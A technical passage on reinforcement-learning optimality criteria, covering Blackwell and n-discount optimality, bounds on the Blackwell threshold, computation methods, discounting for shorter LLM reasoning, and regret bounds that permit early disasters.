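Two policies can have the same gain and the same bias but still differ in when their rewards arrive. The later terms of the Laurent series capture this difference. They are simplest in terms of the interest rate $\rho = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which falls to 0 as $\gamma$ rises to 1. For small enough $\rho$,

$$\gamma V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{\rho} + h^\pi(s) + y_1^\pi(s)\,\rho + y_2^\pi(s)\,\rho^2 + \dots$$

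The factor $\gamma$ on the left only tidies the coefficients and does not change which of two policies has the higher value.

The coefficient $y_1$ is the bias the policy would have if the reward in each state were $-h^\pi(s)$. It equals the bias offset from the previous section, with the free constant chosen so that the offset's long-run average is 0. Each later coefficient follows from the one before it in the same way. For the four-state chain, starting from C with $\gamma = 0.9$, the gain and bias terms sum to 16.667, and adding the next term gives 16.765, compared with the exact value of 16.759.

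### A ladder of criteria

In 1969, Arthur Veinott turned the series into a sequence of optimality criteria. For $n = -1, 0, 1, \dots$, a policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal if, for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$,

$$\liminf_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)^{-n}\big(V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s) - V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)\big) \ge 0.$$

With $n = -1$, the formula multiplies the difference in value by $1-\gamma$, which leaves only the difference in gain in the limit. With $n = 0$, there is no factor, and the limit for two policies with equal gains is their difference in bias. With $n = 1$, the formula divides by $1-\gamma$, so differences that shrink to 0 in proportion to $1-\gamma$ also affect the limit. A policy that is optimal for one value of $n$ is also optimal for every smaller value.

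The smallest case where bias fails to distinguish two policies with different discounted values has three states. At the start, the agent can choose "now", which gives a reward of 1 and leads to a final state with reward 0 forever. Or it can choose "later", which gives 0 and leads to a middle state, where the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to the same final state. Both policies have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, so both are bias optimal. Their discounted values are 1 and $\gamma$, which differ by $1-\gamma$, and this difference tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dividing the difference by $1-\gamma$ gives 1 for "now" relative to "later" and −1 for "later" relative to "now", so only "now" is 1-discount optimal.

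The same thing happens in the leaky trap when the escape probability $e$ is exactly $10^{-8}$, where both routes have a bias of −2,000,001. The safer route's extra loss comes in the first step, while the free route's extra expected loss is spread over roughly the next hundred million steps, so only the free route is 1-discount optimal.

Two policies can still be tied at $n = 1$. Suppose one policy receives rewards of 1, 0 and 1 in its first three steps and another receives 0, 2 and 0, with nothing afterward. Their total rewards are equal, and so are the average times at which the rewards arrive. The discounted values are $1+\gamma^2$ and $2\gamma$, which differ by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so the tie breaks only at $n = 2$, in favor of the first policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the difference is 0.0001.

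Bias already includes a large early loss, so the n-discount criteria with n ≥ 1 matter only when the totals are equal. They then depend on when the rewards and losses occur.

### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proposed a criterion in 1962 that settles all of these ties at once. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some $\bar\gamma < 1$ such that the policy maximizes the discounted value from every state for every discount factor between $\bar\gamma$ and 1. The designer then only has to accept that the discount factor should be close enough to 1, without picking a particular value.

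Every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the standard proof, which shows that the best policy cannot keep changing forever as $\gamma$ approaches 1, with one policy ahead at 0.99, another at 0.999, and so on.

The discounted values of a stationary policy solve the linear equations

$$(I - \gamma P_\pi)\,V_\gamma^\pi = r_\pi.$$

By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two determinants that are polynomials in $\gamma$. The difference between the values of two policies from a given state is therefore also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is 0 everywhere, it equals 0 at only finitely many discount factors. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and finitely many states, there is a threshold below 1 above which the ranking of the policies from each state is fixed. Some deterministic stationary policy is discount optimal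 at a discount factor above this threshold, and it is therefore optimal at every discount factor between the threshold and 1.

The office robot that chooses between small and large jobs has only one crossing. Small jobs are worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and large ones $15\gamma^9/(1-\gamma^{10})$. These are equal when

$$14\gamma^9 = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^8,$$

which has a single positive solution, just below 0.92. Always doing large jobs is the Blackwell-optimal policy.

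When $\rho$ is close to 0, the first nonzero coefficient in the series for the difference between two policies' values outweighs everything after it, so its sign determines which policy is better. Comparing policies near $\gamma = 1$ therefore means comparing their gains first, then their biases to break ties, then $y_1$, and so on. A policy is $n$-discount optimal if it comes first when the comparison stops at the coefficient of $\rho^n$. It is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is $n$-discount optimal for every $n$.

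In a finite MDP with $N$ states, the comparison can stop at $n = N-2$, because $(N-2)$-discount optimality already implies Blackwell optimality. Bias optimality ($n = 0$) is therefore enough when there are two states. With three states, the choice between "now" and "later" shows that $n = 1$ can be necessary.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, prove that far fewer rungs can suffice when all transitions are deterministic. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than $W$ in absolute value, the number of rungs needed grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{N(1+\log W)}$, because a tie that lasts for many rungs requires either large rewards or many steps. The example above, with rewards of 1, 0, 1 against 0, 2, 0, uses a reward of 2. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, a tie that breaks at $n = 2$ needs a fourth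 step, such as 1, 0, 0, 1 against 0, 1, 1, 0. For random transitions, the same method gives only a bound proportional to $N$.

### The Blackwell threshold

A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1, but it may not be the only optimal policy at those discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this makes the definition hard to use in computation, because an algorithm that maximizes discounted reward might return a different policy that earns the same reward.

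Suppose policy A receives rewards of 81, 0 and 100 in its first three steps, policy B receives 0, 180 and 0, and both receive nothing afterward. The difference in value is

$$81 - 180\gamma + 100\gamma^2 = (9-10\gamma)^2.$$

This difference is never negative, so A is optimal for every discount factor and therefore Blackwell optimal. But at $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0, so an algorithm may return B, whose total is lower by 1.

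The Blackwell threshold, which rules out such accidents, is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It is 0.9 in this example and just below 0.92 for the office robot. It is 0 for the choice between careful and reckless, because careful is better by 1,000,000 at every discount factor.

The agent prefers the safer of the two routes past a permanent trap only when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds about $1 - 10^{-8}$. At that threshold the effective horizon is $10^8$ steps, which is also how long the agent needs to recover the reward it loses by taking the safer route. If a designer sets $\gamma = 0.999999$, the agent takes the route that avoids this loss, although its gain is lower.

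If the trap can be escaped, the safer route has the higher discounted value when $\rho + e < 10^{-8}$, so the threshold is very sensitive to the escape probability $e$.

| Escape probability $e$ | Blackwell-optimal route | Blackwell threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | paid | about $1 - 10^{-8}$ |
| $9.99 \times 10^{-9}$ | paid | about $1 - 10^{-11}$ |
| $9.999999 \times 10^{-9}$ | paid | about $1 - 10^{-15}$ |
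| $10^{-8}$ or more | free | 0 |

As $e$ approaches $10^{-8}$ from below, the threshold gets arbitrarily close to 1, even though the number of states and the rewards stay the same. Any general bound must therefore also depend on how finely the probabilities can vary. Allamigeon and colleagues assume that all transition probabilities are fractions with the same denominator $M$ and that the rewards are integers with absolute value at most $W$. They point out that no bound exists without some such assumption.

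### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

Let $\rho_B$ be the interest rate at the Blackwell threshold. Then $1/\rho_B$ is one less than the effective horizon at the threshold, so the threshold is close to 1 when $1/\rho_B$ is large.

Allamigeon and colleagues show that the threshold $\rho_B$ is either 0 or a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients. A positive root of such a polynomial can be close to 0 only if some coefficient is large. For example, the root of $a\rho - 1$ is $1/a$. Cauchy's bound implies that a positive root is at least 1 divided by twice the largest coefficient. The task is then to find polynomials with small coefficients.

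Earlier work compared every policy with every other. Allamigeon and colleagues compare only policies that choose different actions in a single state. This is enough because a policy is discount optimal whenever no change of action in a single state can improve it. The change roughly halves the degree of the polynomials, to at most $N-1$, and shrinks their coefficients considerably. For MDPs with random transitions, it gives

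$$\frac{1}{\rho_B} \le 4W M^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

They also construct an MDP for every $N \ge 2$, $M$ and $W$ with

$$\frac{1}{\rho_B} \ge (2W-1)\,M^{N-1}.$$

The construction amounts to a tower with $N$ floors. On the ground floor, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or take a reward of $-(2W-1)$ to try to climb. At each step of the climb, it moves up one floor with probability $1/M$ and otherwise ends up on the ground floor, where trying again brings the same negative reward. On the top floor, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

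With ten floors, $M = 10$, and $W = 1$, an attempt loses 1 unit of reward and reaches the top with probability $10^{-9}$. Resting has a gain of 0 and climbing a gain of 1, so the Blackwell-optimal policy climbs. But climbing has the higher discounted value only if the effective horizon exceeds about $10^9$ steps, or 32 years at one step per second. The general bound guarantees that a horizon of about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ steps is enough for an MDP of this size.

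The two bounds contain the same power of $M$ and differ mainly by the binomial coefficient. Allamigeon and colleagues call closing that gap an important open problem. Earlier examples had grown only like $2^{N/3}$. The tower's two policies already differ in gain, so deep ties do not explain why the threshold is so close to 1. Even an algorithm that needs only a gain-optimal policy would have to use the same extreme discount factor.

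With deterministic transitions, $M = 1$, so the power of $M$ equals 1. The rewards alone can still bring the threshold close to 1. Suppose an agent can rest for a reward of 0 or repeat a loop that gives a reward of $-(W-1)$ and then $W$ one step later. The loop is worthwhile only if $\gamma > 1 - 1/W$.

Longer loops can do more. Allamigeon and colleagues use the coefficients of a polynomial as the rewards around a loop, and the threshold is then the polynomial's largest root between 0 and 1. From polynomials with roots extremely close to 1, they obtain a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $W$, there are infinitely many $N$ for which some deterministic MDP has

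$$\frac{1}{\rho_B} > W\exp\big(c\,(N\log N)^{1/3}\big).$$

For fixed $W$, their best upper bound for deterministic MDPs grows like $\exp(c'\sqrt{N}\log N)$ for another constant $c'$. The true growth rate lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the horizon can grow faster than any power of $N$, though much more slowly than in the tower.

The lower rungs are much cheaper in the deterministic case. To guarantee $n$-discount optimality, it is enough that

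$$\frac{1}{\rho} > 4W\binom{N+1}{\min\{n+4,\,\lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor\}}.$$

For 100 states and rewards no larger than 1, this gives the following horizons.

| Criterion | Sufficient effective horizon |
|---|---|
| Gain optimality ($n = -1$) | about 670,000 steps |
| Bias optimality ($n = 0$) | about 16 million steps |
| 1-discount optimality | about 320 million steps |
| Blackwell optimality | about $8 \times 10^{29}$ steps |

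A designer who only wants to avoid needless early losses in a deterministic problem can settle for bias optimality, without pursuing stricter criteria, and use a discount factor that ordinary software can handle.

These are all worst-case guarantees, and they can be very loose. The office robot's choice of jobs is a deterministic MDP with ten states and $W = 15$. The general bound gives a horizon of about 28,000 steps, but the horizon actually needed is about 12.

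The bound for random transitions gets worse as the data improve, because finer fractions allow closer ties between policies. If a designer estimates the probabilities by trying each action 1,000 times in each state, then $M = 1{,}000$, and for ten states and $W = 1$ the bound is about $1.8 \times 10^{30}$. With a million trials of each action in each state, it rises to about $1.8 \times 10^{57}$.

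### Computing a Blackwell-optimal policy

Given an upper bound on the threshold, the simplest method is to choose a discount factor above that bound and maximize the discounted value. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced this method for general MDPs in 2023. Algorithms that repeatedly update their estimates are usually far too slow when the discount factor is very close to 1, and double-precision arithmetic rounds $1 - 10^{-17}$ to 1.

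Linear programming, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints, avoids the first problem because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write the discount factor, not on the length of the horizon. The ten-floor tower needs only 13 digits. For 100 floors, the bound is about $8 \times 10^{128}$, so the program needs exact arithmetic with numbers of about 130 digits, which is slow but feasible. The number of digits grows only modestly with the size of the MDP, so Grand-Clément and Petrik's method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input length.

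Two older methods need no discount factor. One solves a linear program with Laurent series in place of numbers. It always finishes, but has no guaranteed limit on its running time. The other solves a nested system of $N+1$ optimality equations in order, starting with those for gain and bias. Michael O'Sullivan and Arthur Veinott showed in 2017 that this requires only three linear programs per equation, or $3(N+1)$ in total, so it also takes polynomial time. When Grand-Clément and Petrik surveyed the two methods, they knew of no public implementation of either.

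Until recently, all known polynomial-time methods for general linear programs could need more arithmetic steps when the data had more digits. Huiberts explains this limitation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* and reports that OpenAI has resolved the question of whether it can be avoided. In November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints.

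The discount factors involved in Blackwell optimality can have very many digits. Once a suitable discount factor has been chosen, applying the new algorithm to the discounted problem finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the number of states and actions. Changing the discount factor from $1 - 10^{-12}$ to $1 - 10^{-129}$ makes each step slower but does not raise the worst-case bound on the number of steps.

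Polynomial-time computation was already possible for a single agent before November, and the new algorithm strengthens that result. Allamigeon and colleagues list the problem as open in October 2026, but for games in which two players with opposite interests take turns controlling the process. For such games, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) at that time listed only quasipolynomial algorithms, which are slightly slower than polynomial ones.

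By late November, Kalai (2026) had listed a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in these games in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 that the average-reward and discounted versions can be reduced to each other in polynomial time. The bound on the threshold also has a manageable number of digits for games, so the new algorithm should yield Blackwell-optimal strategies for both players.

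## Why the refinements decide only ties

Bias optimality, the n-discount criteria and Blackwell optimality all favor careful over reckless, but only because the two actions have exactly the same gain. Suppose reckless still loses 1,000,000 on the first step but then leads to a state of its own, where the reward is $1 + 10^{-9}$ per step. Its gain then exceeds careful's by one billionth, so it is the only gain-optimal choice.

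Reckless is then also the only bias-optimal choice. Its bias is about −1,000,001 and careful's is −1, but bias optimality compares only policies that are already gain optimal, and careful is no longer one of them. The higher rungs give the same answer. The difference in discounted value is

$$V_\gamma^{\text{reckless}} - V_\gamma^{\text{careful}} = 10^{-9}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - 1{,}000{,}000,$$

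which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For $n \ge 0$, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-n}$ in the definition of $n$-discount optimality can only make a positive difference larger. So reckless comes first on every rung, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice.

This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "bad" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Policies are compared by gain first, by bias only if their gains tie, and by $y_1$ only if their biases tie too. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the optimal policies of each order as the best among those that were optimal at the previous order. No advantage in bias can make up for a lower gain, so reckless would still rank first if it lost $10^{30}$ on the first step.

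### How far ahead the agent has to look

Reckless's total reward overtakes careful's after $10^{15}$ steps, or about 32 million years at one step per second, and stays ahead. Under discounting, the difference above is positive only if $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds $10^{15}$, so the effective horizon must also exceed $10^{15}$ steps. The Blackwell threshold, above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, is therefore about $1 - 10^{-15}$.

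| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Discounted value of the extra reward | Loss on the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.0000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.999999 | $10^6$ steps | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| $1 - 10^{-12}$ | $10^{12}$ steps | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $1 - 10^{-15}$ | $10^{15}$ steps | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves a general version of this calculation. Let the span of a policy's bias be the difference between its highest and lowest values over all states. A policy $\pi$ with a lower gain than the best cannot be discount optimal once the effective horizon exceeds

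$$\frac{\operatorname{span}(h^*) + \operatorname{span}(h^\pi)}{g^* - g^\pi},$$

where $h^*$ is the bias of a bias-optimal policy and the gains are those from a state where $\pi$ falls short. For careful, this gives $1.000002 \times 10^{15}$ steps, very close to the true figure. In Boone's own example, an agent can take a single bonus at the price of a slightly lower gain, and the formula is exact: the horizon is the bonus divided by the difference in gain.

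Boone also gives a weaker bound that is easier to compute, for MDPs in which every policy keeps visiting every state. With rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of $2D/\Delta$ steps is enough, where $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy and $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero shortfall from the best gain. If $D$ is 1,000 steps, this horizon is two million steps when $\Delta$ is 0.001 and two trillion when $\Delta$ is $10^{-9}$.

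Designers wouldn't normally use a discount factor of $1 - 10^{-15}$. With an ordinary one such as 0.99, the agent prefers careful by a wide margin. So in this example, an agent that uses plain discounting avoids an early loss that a Blackwell-optimal agent accepts.

### Discounting and late disasters

Discounting has the opposite weakness. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 1,000,000 that comes 1,375 steps from now counts about as much as a loss of 1 now. At one step per second, an agent would accept that loss 23 minutes from now to gain slightly more than 1 immediately. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, it would make the same trade if the loss were about 160 days away.

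A designer can try to offset this with a larger penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large the penalty must be if an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives the penalty at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty must exceed $\gamma^{-H} - 1$, where $H$ is the delay between the mistake and the violation it leads to. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 1.7 for a delay of 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The designer therefore has to know in advance how long a mistake can take to cause harm.

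*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests keeping two estimates of risk. The agent learns with a discounted estimate, which helps the algorithm converge but gives more weight to errors in the near future. It can then use an undiscounted estimate to check whether the risk is within the permitted limit.

Late benefits shrink in the same way. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward per step or walk $H$ steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. It stays if the tiny reward exceeds $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, which Denis calls typical, a reward of 0.00003 per step is enough to keep it from a place 100 steps away.

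### A tie that no amount of data can confirm

A learning agent has only estimates of its rewards, so it has to judge whether two gains are equal or only close. Boone and Tuynman show how hard this is using an example with two states and one unknown number, $\theta$. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to state 2 for a reward of 0. In state 2, it can stay for a reward of $2 + \theta$ or move to state 1 for a reward of 3. It observes each reward with random noise of standard deviation 1.

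If $\theta$ is negative, the agent should settle in state 1. If $\theta$ is positive, it should settle in state 2, even if it starts in state 1 and has to give up a reward of 2 to get there. If $\theta$ is exactly 0, both policies have a gain of 2, and the bias decides. Settling in state 1 has a bias of 0 from state 1 and 1 from state 2, while settling in state 2 has a bias of −2 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, so settling in state 1 is better. Each value of $\theta$ therefore has exactly one bias-optimal policy, which switches from settling in state 1 to settling in state 2 as $\theta$ rises above 0.

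Suppose that $\theta$ is 0. After a billion observations, the agent knows $\theta$ to within about 0.00006 with 95% confidence, but that range still includes positive values, for which settling in state 1 is wrong. More data narrows the range but never rules out every positive value. An algorithm that stopped at some point and certified state 1 would be almost as likely to see similar data and do the same if $\theta$ were positive but extremely small.

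The agent can still make good guesses. Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, explores at random, builds a model from its observations and looks for the best policy in that model, one order at a time. At step $t$, it treats actions as tied if they differ by no more than $t^{-1/4}$, and passes all of them on to the next order. The estimation errors shrink faster, roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, so true ties eventually stay within the tolerance. Real differences eventually exceed it because the tolerance shrinks to 0. The probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy tends to 0 for every order, from gain optimality to Blackwell optimality.

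But an algorithm may be unable to detect when its recommended policy has become correct. Boone and Tuynman call a policy Bellman optimal if its own gain and bias solve the two nested equations for the gain. They prove that in a communicating MDP, an algorithm can stop in finite time with a guaranteed bound on its probability of error if and only if the MDP has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy.

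At $\theta = 0$, two policies pass the test, while for any other $\theta$ only one does. Under the policy that settles in state 2, for example, staying in state 1 has value 2 + (−2) = 0 and leaving has value 0 + 0 = 0, so the two actions tie in the equation even though staying has the higher bias.

The condition is the same whichever order of optimality the agent seeks. Gain optimality is no easier to certify, even though both policies are gain-optimal at $\theta = 0$. The first is wrong if $\theta$ is slightly positive and the second if it is slightly negative, so an algorithm cannot safely certify either. The general proof is similar. If an MDP has several Bellman-optimal policies, at least two of them can each become the only gain-optimal policy after an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities.

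Even when stopping is possible, it can take an extremely long time. The amount of data needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the smallest difference between actions. If $\theta = 10^{-9}$, moving from state 1 to state 2 yields a net gain after about two billion steps, or 63 years at one step per second. The agent needs about $4 \times 10^{18}$ observations to establish with reasonable confidence that $\theta$ is positive, which would take 127 billion years at the same rate.

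### What an agent can do with estimated rewards

If an agent ranks its estimates strictly, random errors will break almost every tie between separate recurrent classes. Suppose careful and reckless lead to two different states that both have a true average reward of 1 per step. The agent's estimates of these averages will almost certainly differ, and it will choose reckless about half the time, however large its transient loss is. Requiring bias optimality doesn't help, because the agent almost never finds a tie for the bias to break.

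A tolerance like HOPE's prevents this, but its size determines which losses the agent accepts. HOPE's tolerance falls below $10^{-9}$ only after $10^{36}$ steps, so HOPE can treat a difference that small as a tie for any realistic length of time. If a designer instead fixed the tolerance at, say, $10^{-6}$, the agent would ignore smaller differences in gain but would still accept a loss of any size for a larger difference. With an advantage just above the tolerance, the agent would need almost $10^{18}$ steps to recover a loss of $10^{12}$.

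Boone and Tuynman find it more promising to learn policies that are only close to optimal. Denis's experiments show that whether this works depends on how the designer measures closeness. Denis used delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a policy whose discounted value is within a chosen margin of the best. The agent could stay near a small reward or travel to a large one, and the discount factor was just above the point where traveling becomes better, about 0.8472. With a margin of 0.05, the agent settled on the small reward in each of the five runs, after about 26 billion samples. The learned policies were within the margin but were not even gain optimal.

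In five more runs with a discount factor of 0.85 and a margin of 0.1, the algorithm always found the better policy. The two policies' values still differed by only about 0.0025, far less than the margin, so the guarantee did not ensure this result.

### Ties that hold by design

Exact ties are not always a coincidence, however. In the original version of careful and reckless, both actions lead to the same state, so the agent uses one estimate of the later reward for both. An error in that estimate changes both gains equally, and the tie remains. An agent that knows that both actions lead to the same state can therefore choose careful with confidence. Boone and Tuynman's theorem does not assume that the agent knows this.

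Many ordinary tasks have this structure. Dewanto and Gallagher note that researchers usually model a task that ends, such as a game, by adding a final state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. Every policy then has a gain of 0, so the choice between policies depends on the bias, which here is the expected total reward. If all policies reach the same goal but differ in expected total reward, as in a case that Mahadevan describes, the one with the highest total is bias optimal, and no other policy has a higher gain.

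In these tasks, the total reward takes first place in the lexicographic order and its timing takes second.

### Short answers among the correct ones

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that solve math problems. The model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it finishes, a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly set the discount factor to 1 for language models, since every answer has a finite length. Two policies with the same success rate are then tied, even if one writes ten times as much.

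With a discount factor slightly below 1, the value of a policy is approximately

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $L$ is the average length of the correct answers. The error is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the success rate comes first and the length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate and, among the policies that share it, the shortest correct answers on average. The result also holds when the designer can choose only from a limited set of policies.

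If the discount factor is too low, the agent accepts more failures to finish sooner. In a small example from the paper, one policy always succeeds but takes slightly more than three steps on average, while another takes two steps but sometimes fails. If the first takes 3.1 steps and the second succeeds 90% of the time, the first has the higher value only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.908.

Blackwell optimality, by contrast, favors any gain in accuracy, however many extra tokens it takes. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time using 200 tokens per answer, and another is right 90.01% of the time using 20,000. The second is Blackwell optimal, although a discounted agent would prefer it only with an effective horizon of more than about 180 million tokens.

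Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting. They discounted the reward for correctness according to the number of reasoning tokens, but not the separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

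| Model | Test | Accuracy without / with discounting (%) | Average length without / with discounting (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 / 91.1 | 218 / 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 / 64.6 | 491 / 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 / 81.1 | 125 / 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 / 24.8 | 328 / 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 / 61.0 | 1,134 / 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 / 19.3 | 1,264 / 800 |
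| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 / 29.9 | 554 / 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 / 35.7 | 1,060 / 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 / 59.5 | 737 / 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 / 10.7 | 891 / 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 / 27.4 | 522 / 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 / 34.8 | 798 / 684 |

The answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. The theory predicts equal accuracy, so it does not explain the gains of about ten points on AMC 2023. Ayoub and colleagues leave open whether shorter reasoning helps models generalize.

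They tried several discount factors, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and picked the one with the shortest answers. So they applied the lexicographic rule themselves when they selected the models. The experiments show that these models could write much less without losing accuracy, but not that a discount factor chosen in advance would have preserved accuracy. When they varied the discount factor for a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened its answers but could also reduce its accuracy.

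In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on longer tasks, in which a request requires several apps. Training without discounting worked better for all three model sizes. Discounting by 0.95 per turn made the attempts shorter, but the models failed more of the hard tasks. This is consistent with the theory, because at 0.95 a success after 40 turns counts for only about an eighth as much as an immediate one, and the hard tasks are likely to be those that need many turns.

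Some designers try to write the order of priorities directly into the reward. *HMPO* (2026) describes its reward as a strict hierarchy with correctness first and length second, but a model with a lower success rate can still score higher. Only correct answers below a length budget earn anything, and shorter ones earn more. In the simplest version of the formula, a correct answer at half the budget earns 0.71 and one at a tenth of the budget earns 0.99. A model that is right 80% of the time at a tenth of the budget therefore scores higher than one that is always right at half the budget.

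It is also unclear how often long and short answers tie. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with several methods of length control and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. A designer can shorten answers to that length without losing accuracy, but shortening them further lowers it. The paper also finds that a model's most common answer to a question keeps getting more accurate as the reasoning gets longer, even where the accuracy of single answers levels off or falls. If a designer scores the model on its most common answer, longer reasoning still brings small gains in accuracy, and under Blackwell optimality any such gain outweighs the extra length.

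## Why guarantees for learning agents forgive early disasters

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn by trial and error, and some of its trials go badly. Theorists usually score such an agent by its regret, the amount by which its total reward falls short of $T$ times the best attainable gain:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = T\,g^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t.$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to judge how an agent performs while it learns, not only its final policy.

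The average reward over $T$ steps is $g^*(s_0) - \mathrm{Regret}(T)/T$, so it approaches the best attainable average, $g^*(s_0)$, exactly when regret grows more slowly than $T$. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the usual term "no-regret" for algorithms that guarantee this, although their total regret can still grow without limit.

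Suppose a learner tries the reckless action first and then earns 1 at every step. Its regret is 1,000,001 after the first step and stays there, while a learner that starts with the careful action has a regret of 1. Both regrets are constant, so both learners reach the best attainable average. A small enough bound on total regret would rule out the reckless action, but the usual bounds are far too large for that.

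### How rescaling hides the size of a disaster

Jaksch and colleagues prove a bound for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm considers all the MDPs that are plausible given its data, picks the one with the highest attainable gain, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recomputes the policy whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions per state, and $D$ the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent uses the fastest policy for each pair. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

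$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le 34\,D S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

For an MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, a corollary of the bound implies with 95% confidence that the average shortfall is at most 0.01 after about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ steps.

Suppose that one action in this MDP has a reward of −1,000,000, while all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. To apply the theorem, a researcher adds 1,000,000 to every reward and divides by 1,000,001. The disaster becomes 0, a reward of 0 becomes about 0.999999, and a reward of 1 remains 1.

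On the new scale, the guarantee is still a shortfall of at most 0.01 per step after $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ steps, which is about 10,000 per step on the original scale. The guarantee would therefore permit a disaster every 100 steps, or 150 billion disasters in all. The new scale also shrinks differences in ordinary performance to almost nothing, since an agent that earns 0 forever instead of 1 falls short by only one millionth per step.

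Converting the bound back to the original scale multiplies it by the width of the reward range, 1,000,001. This factor doesn't depend on $T$, so the average still converges to the optimum. But because the bound grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 on the original scale takes about $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ steps, almost two trillion times as many.

UCRL2 may do much better than its bound in a particular MDP, but no algorithm can do so in every MDP. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some MDP with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20 gives an expected regret of at least 670,000 after $10^{12}$ steps. Scaled to a reward range of 1,000,001, that regret is equivalent to at least 670,000 disasters, so a better algorithm cannot remove the dependence on the reward range. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein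 Inequalities* (2019) gives an algorithm that matches this kind of lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the environment has to be communicating

The bound is finite only if the diameter $D$ is finite, which requires the MDP to be communicating. In such an MDP, an agent that enters a bad region can return within $D$ steps on average. The detour therefore reduces total reward by at most about $D$ times the reward range, which is 10 in the original example and about 10 million with the disaster included. A good algorithm makes such mistakes less and less often.

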